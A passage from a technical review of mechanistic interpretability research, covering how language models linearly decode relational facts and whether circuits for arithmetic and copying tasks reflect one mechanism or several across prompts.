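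Frequency also affects whether the model knows the facts, and the two effects are hard to separate. In the final models, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average. Only two of the 24 relations had much higher accuracy than causality, and both were rare in the training text. One was the constellation of a star, which OLMo 7B gets right 84% of the time with a causality of only 44%. Each star and its constellation appear together about 21 times on average. So for most relations, a linear map works for the facts this model recalls well, and these results give less reason to suspect a separate nonlinear mechanism than the results for GPT-J do.

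The correlation doesn't show that frequency causes the linear structure, because frequent relations differ from rare ones in other ways, such as many of them being about countries. To test this, one could train a small model on each of two versions of the same text, one with extra sentences about chief executives, and compare the maps at equal accuracy.

### Predicting the fit without the relation

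Perhaps the map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state before the model reads the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using 28 relations, mainly in OLMo 3 7B. They computed derivatives as for an LRE, but with the neutral prompt "… is known for" and other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They applied the averaged derivatives to the difference between one subject's state and the others', then decoded the result. Finally, they checked how highly this result ranked the answer the model gives to the real question.

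The median rank was about 3 for a city's country and about 32,000 for a company's chief executive. Across the 28 relations, this ranking correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.74, although its calculation didn't use the relation or its answers. The correlation was positive in all seven models tested, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74. The particular method isn't essential, since the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better in three of the models, though only barely in one.

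The number of subjects per answer correlated only weakly with LRE faithfulness (0.36), but it helps explain the exceptions. The maps were even worse than the ranking predicted for fathers, mothers and chief executives, relations that have a different answer for almost every subject. Joint appearances in the training text correlated at 0.46, much less than in Merullo and colleagues' study, but the studies used different models, ways of counting and measures of fit, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

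The ranking is much less useful for individual facts. Within relations, the median correlation between a fact's rank here and its rank under the LRE was only 0.24. Confusion over names explains some of the mismatch. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which suggests that the model confused him with the rabbi Henry Sobel.

Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts of the maps, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model knows both cities. The map for capitals gave 12 correct capitals, and again 12 when the researchers kept its offset but replaced its subject term, βWs, with the one from the map for largest cities. The opposite swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The offset alone gave no correct answers for either relation. They repeated the test with the sport and playing position of 24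 athletes, and swapping the subject terms again changed the results very little.

In these cases, the offset largely determines which relation the map's output fits, while the subject term supplies facts that are useful for either relation. This is close to the sum of separate contributions that Chughtai and colleagues describe. It is also better evidence of a shared mechanism than two good fits would be, though it covers only two pairs of closely related relations. With a subject term from a prompt about currencies, the maps kept only 6 of their 12 capitals and 5 of their 12 largest cities. Fathers and mothers would be a harder test, but their maps almost never give the right name, so the exchange can't be tested on them.

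A linear map can also fit some subjects of a relation much better than others. The map for capitals was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset but only five of the 13 that the researchers added, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris as the capital of both Ivory Coast and Morocco.

### Different maps from one rule

Two relations can have completely different matrices and still share a mechanism. Suppose s₁ encodes an athlete's sport and s₂ their country, and the model computes

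F = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂

where the relation sets r₁ and r₂. If the prompt asks for the sport, r = (1, 0), and W is (1, 0). If it asks for the country, r = (0, 1), and W is (0, 1). The matrices have nothing in common, but the rule is the same and only one of its inputs has changed.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of structure in GPT-J. They trained the maps on correct answers instead of using derivatives, then tried each relation's map on the subjects of every other relation. The three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65 in every combination. The maps for a landmark's country and a country's language also worked on each other's subjects to some extent. The researchers conclude that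 a map extracts a general property, such as country or gender, rather than one specific relation.

They then replaced the 47 separate matrices, which had 788 million numbers in total, with one formula that makes each relation's matrix a weighted mixture of shared ones. The formula used fewer than a million numbers and fitted the facts better than separate matrices limited to a simple form. On a larger set of 79 relations, it scored 0.42 for new subjects, compared with 0.30 for always giving the relation's most common answer. It worked for new relations only if it had learned from a very similar one.

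Arithmetic gave a much clearer result. Christ and colleagues treated "plus 6" or "minus 3" as a relation between two numbers and trained the formula on some of these operations. It was right 96% of the time on operations left out of training. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J's number vectors would explain this. Adding 6 turns every number by the same 216 degrees on the period-10 circle, and a different operation only changes the angle. Rotation by a fixed angle is a linear map. But because the researchers trained the formula on correct answers, its accuracy shows that the answers can be calculated from GPT-J's number vectors, not that GPT-J adds this way.

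### Made-up subjects and hallucination

A linear map gives an answer for any input, including the state for a subject that doesn't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore suspected that models would invent answers more often for relations that a linear map fits well. They asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 200 questions for each of 15 relations, all about made-up subjects such as the company Dalete Systems and the landmark Tedoso Hall. They used another model to sort the replies into refusals and invented answers, and its labels matched a manual check in all 200 cases.

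To measure linearity, the researchers trained a linear map on three quarters of the real facts for a relation. On the remaining facts, they measured how much closer the map brought the subject's vector to the direction of the answer's vector. This score correlates with LRE faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations.

In all four models, relations that were closer to linear produced more invented answers, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. This also held for two larger models, including one with 123 billion parameters. When the subjects were real, wrong answers for these relations were more often of the right kind, such as a real but incorrect country (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models often made up a person.

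Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of the cause. A country is easier to guess than a chief executive, whatever the mechanism, and their checks reduce this concern but don't remove it. Companies may also train chat models to be more cautious about naming people than countries. One could test the proposed cause by changing the state of a made-up subject along the directions that W uses. If the map is responsible, the country the model names should change as the map predicts.

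### Scores that default answers inflate

Some of the good fits are less impressive than they look. With β = 0, the map consists only of the offset and gives the same answer for every subject, yet its average LRE faithfulness in GPT-J is 0.17, compared with 0.59 at β = 2.25. Merullo and colleagues left out the relation between a landmark and its continent because 74% of its answers in the dataset are Antarctica. GPT-J's map for this relation scores 0.56, so always answering "Antarctica" would probably do better.

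Scoring only the first token makes this worse. OLMo 3 begins its answer to the question about a person's university with "University" for 54 of 91 people, or 59%. The map's LRE faithfulness for this relation is also 0.59, so the map may just be repeating that word. Rohweder and colleagues at first found perfect scores for the birth and election years of presidents because the first token of every answer was a space. The scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79 after they corrected this.

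Because of these problems, the share of linear relations is probably lower than 48%. Shared first tokens and common answers make it easier to score well, so they don't explain the poor fits. The names of the 287 chief executives in the dataset start with only 208 different tokens in GPT-J, and the map still almost never predicts the right one.

### From a poor fit to a different mechanism

Hernandez and colleagues infer from the poor fit for chief executives that GPT-J recalls them with a more complicated, nonlinear method. This may be true, but the map could also fail because it leaves out information the model uses. Its only input is s, the state of one token at one layer, and the rest of the prompt is held fixed. The derivatives with respect to s don't capture the effect of the company's name if later layers read it from an earlier token, or of information about the company that the model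 has already copied to the tokens of the question.

For chief executives, the fit was poor at every layer. For other relations, the choice of layer can decide whether the relation counts as linear, and Rohweder and colleagues chose layers using the same subjects they scored the maps on. The wording of the question may also matter. Hernandez and colleagues tried four ways of asking for a capital and found almost no effect. But Rohweder and colleagues report that *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that linearity varies with the phrasing as well as the model and layer. That paper used a stricter test, which compares all the model's probabilities and not only the top answer.

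The answer may also be linearly encoded in s even if the model reads it out nonlinearly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe how this could work. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations. Each subject's vector became a sum of components, one per relation, and a linear map could recover the answers from it almost perfectly. The MLP then selected the component for the given relation.

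To check that the MLP didn't store the facts itself, the researchers froze it, invented new facts and rewrote the subject vectors to contain them. The frozen MLP still produced the correct answer to many of the new questions. When they made the vectors too small to hold all the facts, about 80% of the errors were answers to a different question about the right subject. These models use the same nonlinear mechanism for every relation, so if the selector behaved like the step function above, an LRE could fail even though the facts were stored linearly.

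Large models also seem to contain more linear information than eight derivatives reveal. For three pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on many facts from an existing benchmark and tested them on new subjects. The classifiers ranked the first token of the right answer highest for 53 to 55% of the facts, about three to four times as often as a constant answer would. But the selector experiments cover only the small models, so nobody has shown that large ones retrieve facts this way.

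Being able to read an answer from s also doesn't show that the model uses it. Hernandez and colleagues told GPT-J twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked for the capital. On such prompts, GPT-J almost always repeated the false answer and gave the correct one only 2% of the time. The LRE still ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time.

Combining a trained classifier with an intervention would therefore help with chief executives. If a classifier trained on many companies can identify the chief executives of new ones, s contains that information, and the researchers could then delete the directions the classifier uses. If GPT-J could no longer name the chief executives, it probably gets them from the same place as capitals, and only the readout differs. If it still named them correctly, the answer must reach the output by another route, which would be much stronger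 evidence of a different mechanism than the 6%.

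## Comparing circuits across prompts: real variation or an effect of the method?

A difference between two circuits, like a poor linear fit, can come from the method as easily as from the model. Researchers who publish a single circuit per task don't show how much it would change with other prompts. In 2026, three groups extracted many circuits from the same models to measure this, and two of the groups included addition.

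### A separate circuit for every prompt

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks include two-digit additions such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", logical expressions and school science questions. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts.

The researchers scored the parts of the model with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a fast approximation to activation patching. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a part's activation between two prompts by the answer's average sensitivity to that activation at several points between the prompts. The circuit for a prompt is the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with MLP neurons.

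Their measure, *Reuse*, starts from the parts that appear in at least half of the circuits for a task, which together form a consensus circuit. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to this consensus. In an invented example with four prompts and three parts per circuit:

| Prompt | Parts in its circuit | Share found in at least half of the circuits | Share found in all circuits |
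|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 1, 5, 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 1, 2, 7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 58% | 33% |

Across models and tasks, the median Reuse was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Picking 10% of the neurons at random for each prompt would give 0%, because each neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits and almost never in 500. So the neuron circuits have a little more in common than random ones would.

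The 88.6% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so each circuit can include 24 of them. For addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so two sums would have nearly the same circuit even if they used entirely different neurons inside those blocks.

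Unrelated tasks also share most of their components. In the Gemma models, the consensus circuit for logical expressions was identical to the one for working out who received an object in a sentence. Across all models, removing a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. Finding that two sums depend on the same heads and MLP blocks is therefore very weak evidence that the model computes them in the same way.

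### The figures for addition

Li and Subramani report the sizes of their circuits for each task, and these sizes put limits on Reuse for addition. A part of the consensus circuit appears in at least half of the single-prompt circuits and at most in all of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, all 28 MLP blocks also appear in every circuit for addition, which narrows the range for components. The limits for this model are:

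| Parts | Kept for each sum | In the consensus circuit | Reuse must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, top 10% | 70 | 57 | 61% and 81% |
| MLP neurons, top 10% | about 22,900 | 916 | 2% and 4% |
| MLP neurons, top 1% | about 2,290 | 304 | 7% and 13% |

Addition is thus a fairly typical task in this respect, but removing the components exclusive to it has an unusual effect. Li and Subramani compared the component circuits of two tasks at a time, using only components that appear in all 1,000 circuits of a task, and removed those that belong to just one of the two. Removing addition's exclusive components reduced the model's accuracy by 95% on sums and by 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Some heads or blocks therefore seem to matter much more for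 sums than for the other tasks tested.

Gemma 2 2B has about 850 consensus neurons for addition, or 0.4% of its MLP neurons. Setting them to zero left the model unable to add, while removing another task's consensus neurons lowered its addition accuracy by roughly 30%. These results don't show that the 850 neurons do the adding, since the model might need them just to read two numbers.

The low figure for neurons also depends on what counts as a part. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis for Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns to describe the model's running state with few active units. Reuse for addition rose from 4% to 41%. Some of this increase comes from size, because the feature circuits had only about 1,100 to 3,100 features per prompt, compared with about 24,000 neurons. But even if we keep only the top 1% of neurons (about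 2,400), Reuse can't exceed 15%. The same model therefore looks much more consistent on the same sums when we describe it in features. Either neurons split up something that stays fairly constant from sum to sum, or the features miss real differences. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the features leave up to about half of the variance in some layers unexplained.

### The choice of the other sum

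Some of the variation between neuron circuits probably comes from the second prompt, which the researchers picked at random for each addition. Suppose a neuron responds to even results, and the first prompt is "47 + 63 =", whose answer is 110. If the other sum is 12 + 24 = 36, the neuron is about equally active on both and gets a score near zero. If the other sum is 12 + 25 = 37, the neuron may get a high score and enter the circuit. The circuit for 47 + 63 can therefore change even though the model processes that prompt in the same way.

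An easy way to measure this effect is to extract several circuits for the same sum, each with a different partner. If two circuits for 47 + 63 overlap no more than a circuit for 47 + 63 overlaps with one for 28 + 31, we can learn little from the 3.9% about whether the model uses different mechanisms for different sums.

The attribution method has a large effect too. Li and Subramani repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary sensitivities with those of a modified version of the model. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, had an average index of 0.56. Agreement between the methods on neurons was highest for addition, at 0.32 to 0.43.

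The contrast between components and neurons remains when the method changes to RelP, with a median Reuse of 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons. But a list of heads for small sums from one paper can't be compared with a list for large sums from another if the papers used different methods.

### Why a fixed set of neurons can still be enough

Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic with a fixed set of 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model. This is compatible with a Reuse of 2 to 4%, because a fixed set can be enough for every sum even if different sums use different parts of it. In the example with prompts A to D, parts 1 to 7 together are enough for all four prompts, although each prompt uses only three of them and A shares just one with C.

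The threshold also excludes the neurons that make up a bag of heuristics. Only about 9% of the subtractions in Nikankin and colleagues' study have a result from 150 to 180, so a neuron that matters only for these can't appear in half of the circuits. The same is true of a neuron that matters only for sums ending in 3. Both could still rank high when effects are averaged over prompts, if their effect is large when they are active.

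Finally, the circuits contain far more neurons than the model probably needs. Each circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains about 22,900 neurons, seven times as many as the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept for each operator in Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Most of these 22,900 must contribute very little, and the order of thousands of tiny scores is probably close to random. The figures for addition fit this explanation, since Reuse is higher among the top 1% of neurons than among the top 10%. But Reuse among the top 1% is still only 7 to 13%, so tiny scores can't be the whole explanation.

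The remaining variation is compatible with either one rule or several, as the invented example of N_t neurons for comparing years shows. Low Reuse shows that the important neurons change from sum to sum, which recordings of single neurons had already suggested. Finding out whether the steps also change requires testing what the circuits do.

### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a task where one would expect a single mechanism. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The words in each prompt are all about equally common in the model's training text. The researchers compared four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a control group that mixes them. They used only lowercase words and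 matched word lengths between bands, so that rare words wouldn't also be longer.

They applied this to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, drawing three fresh samples of words for each of the five bands, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with its value on a prompt without the repetition, and permanently removes the connection if the model's output barely changes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this left about 2.6% of the 80,581 connections.

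The circuits for different bands had clearly different connections, and those for rarer words were consistently larger. These differences are weak evidence that Pythia has a special mechanism for rare words, because the connections found for only one band also helped on the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. When the researchers swapped internal representations between prompts from different bands, the model could use one band's representations in place of another's. They call this mismatch between the circuits' different connections and their shared function "phantom specialization".

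Redundancy is a plausible explanation. If two heads can each deliver the target word, ACDC can delete one of them as long as the other remains. Suppose deleting the first head's connection changes the output by slightly less than the permitted amount on one sample of prompts and by slightly more on another. The search on the first sample then deletes that connection and keeps the second head, while the search on the other sample keeps the first head. Repeated searches within a single band produced circuits that differed in this way but computed the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite work on tiny networks trained on logical functions, where an exhaustive search found many different circuits that made no errors.

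Their result depends on how strictly one tests a circuit. Suppose the search selects a connection from head A to MLP 10. A strict test keeps only this connection, but a looser test keeps everything that head A sends to any later part of the model. The looser test raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points. It could also make transfer look easy, because it keeps many connections that the search deleted, and these can improve accuracy on the other group's prompts.

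### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

Finding no difference between circuits means little if the tests couldn't have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two known rules, with a cue in each prompt indicating which to use. One rule is to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of word pairs. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. The researchers then ran their usual search and comparisons on these six models and found differences in both the circuits' structure and what the circuits could do.

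This control makes the result for rare and common words much more convincing. But the control is an easy case, because copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair are very different rules. Two ways of adding would probably share the parts that read the numbers and write the answer, so their circuits would be harder to tell apart.

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their tests could miss very small advantages of a circuit on its own band, and that they did not examine differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Their circuits consist of connections between heads and whole MLP blocks, so their method also could not have detected a change in which neurons are used within a block. That limits what we can conclude from the study about arithmetic, where most of the variation seems to be inside the MLP blocks. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement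 gave the same pattern as copying. In both tasks, though, there is no obvious reason for the mechanism to change with word frequency, whereas in arithmetic it might change with the size of a number or the need to carry.

### Five kinds of addition prompt

Rai and colleagues varied the prompts more. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Their circuits contain the top 5% of the connections between components, mostly chosen with EAP-IG. Only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, out of the three models they used, could do the addition task reliably and treats the numbers involved as single tokens. The five variants for addition are:

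- two numbers in symbols, such as "10 + 50 ="
- three numbers in symbols, such as "10 + 30 + 20 ="
- a question that begins "What is the addition of" and gives two numbers
- a question that asks for the sum of two numbers
- a question that asks how much one number plus another is

The researchers compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gives five pairs. Three of the pairs transfer in both directions and two in only one direction. None fails in both. The circuit faithfulness scores for two of the pairs were:

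| Circuit found on | Tested on | Transferred circuit | Test variant's own circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two numbers | three numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| three numbers | two numbers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| symbols | "What is the addition of" | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| "What is the addition of" | symbols | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

The three question forms shared more connections, with a Jaccard index of 0.51 to 0.56, and transferred about equally well. For comparison, Rai and colleagues report an index of 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant and 0.026 for random sets of connections. So the circuits for two and three numbers differ by more than a repeated search would explain, yet each performs the other's task as well as its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same pattern for rare and common words.

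The two failures are also tiny. No transferred addition circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the variant's own circuit. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeds the difference they would expect from a new sample of test prompts, which for addition is only 0.013 to 0.031. This margin leaves out variation from the circuit search, because they keep the circuit fixed while varying the test prompts. A new search on fresh sums could easily move the score by 0.03, so I don't read these failures as evidence of different mechanisms.

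The result for sums of two and three numbers depends on the search method. With EAP, a cruder approximation than EAP-IG, the two-number circuit scored 0.83 on sums of three numbers, while the three-number circuit scored 0.91. The three-number circuit still worked on sums of two numbers. This might mean that adding three numbers involves an extra step, but it would be odd for a real extra step to disappear under the more accurate EAP-IG.

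The five variants differ in how the question is worded or how many numbers it contains, not in whether the sums are small or large or involve a carry. The ablation can also miss differences in how the model handles wording, because the values it substitutes come from another sum in the same form and preserve whatever the two prompts have in common. The results therefore suggest that Llama uses much the same heads and MLP blocks to process the numbers in all five forms, but they don't show whether it uses the same neurons.

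Across all four tasks, circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. These totals mostly reflect one task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In it, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Some of the failures on this task are large enough to need an explanation. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth scored 0.93 on the same questions.

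### One circuit for two tasks

The circuit that Rai and colleagues found for a mixture of two tasks seems to contain two mechanisms, so good transfer is not strong evidence of a shared one. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own prompts and 0.12 on addition. When they searched on an equal mixture of both, they found a circuit that was no larger but scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

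Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98% were also in the separate circuits: 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. But with EAP, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes, so the search mostly found the addition mechanism and missed the one for boxes.

The same could happen within addition if Llama added small and large numbers differently. To avoid this, Rai and colleagues tried grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They recorded which connections mattered for each prompt, used a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns, and found a circuit for each group.

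The clustering separated different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it also put most prompts from the seven pairs that fail in both directions into different groups. But the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants for only four of these pairs, and random groups produced some boundary of this kind for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The method may help suggest where to look, as may the prompt families that other researchers found in GPT-2 small, but finding a cluster of sums does not establish that the model uses a separate mechanism for them.

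### Testing a claim that carrying changes the mechanism

To test whether Llama 3.1 8B uses different mechanisms for additions with and without a carry from the units, researchers should first match the two groups of sums by result. For example, 36 + 59 needs a carry and 31 + 64 does not, but both make 95. Without this matching, neurons that respond to particular results could make the groups look different even if the model used the same mechanism for both.

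The next step is to split each group at random, find a circuit for each half with the same settings, and repeat this with different partner sums. If the circuits for the two halves of the carry group have a Jaccard index of 0.58, and the carry and no-carry circuits have one of 0.55, then carry and no-carry circuits differ about as much as two circuits for the same kind of sum. An index of 0.35 between the carry and no-carry circuits would show a difference in structure, though such a difference may mean little, as the circuits for two and three numbers show.

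The next step is to test whether a circuit found on one group of prompts works on another, keeping only the selected connections or neurons and not everything their sources send out. Researchers should compare each transferred circuit with several circuits found on the target group, to account for variation between searches. How far the transferred circuit falls short matters as much as whether the difference is statistically significant. It would also help to compare the circuit's errors with the full model's. Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for this because it gets about a fifth of Li and Subramani's two-digit additions wrong. If a circuit gives the right answer where the full model gives a wrong one, it leaves out something that contributes to the model's behaviour, even if its average score is high.

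If transfer fails, exchanging intermediate quantities can help to show why. Both 24 + 69 and 22 + 71 make 93, but only 24 + 69 needs a carry. While the model computes 36 + 59, which also needs a carry, one could replace the values along the directions that seem to represent the last digit with those from each of these sums. The model should answer 93 in both cases if it represents the last digit in the same way with and without a carry. If only the values from 24 + 69 work, the model's processing of the two kinds of sum probably differs by this point. The exchange has to happen before the model finishes adding, because two different methods could still store the finished sum in the same form.

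Finally, the tests need controls with known answers. A small model trained to use two different rules for addition would show whether the tests can detect a second mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' cue task did for copying. Running them on a model with only one rule would be just as useful. The network that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23 is a good candidate, because a single formula describes all 512 of its neurons. If the tests found separate mechanisms for different sums in that network, the result would be an error caused by one rule being spread over many neurons, and the same result on Llama would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms.
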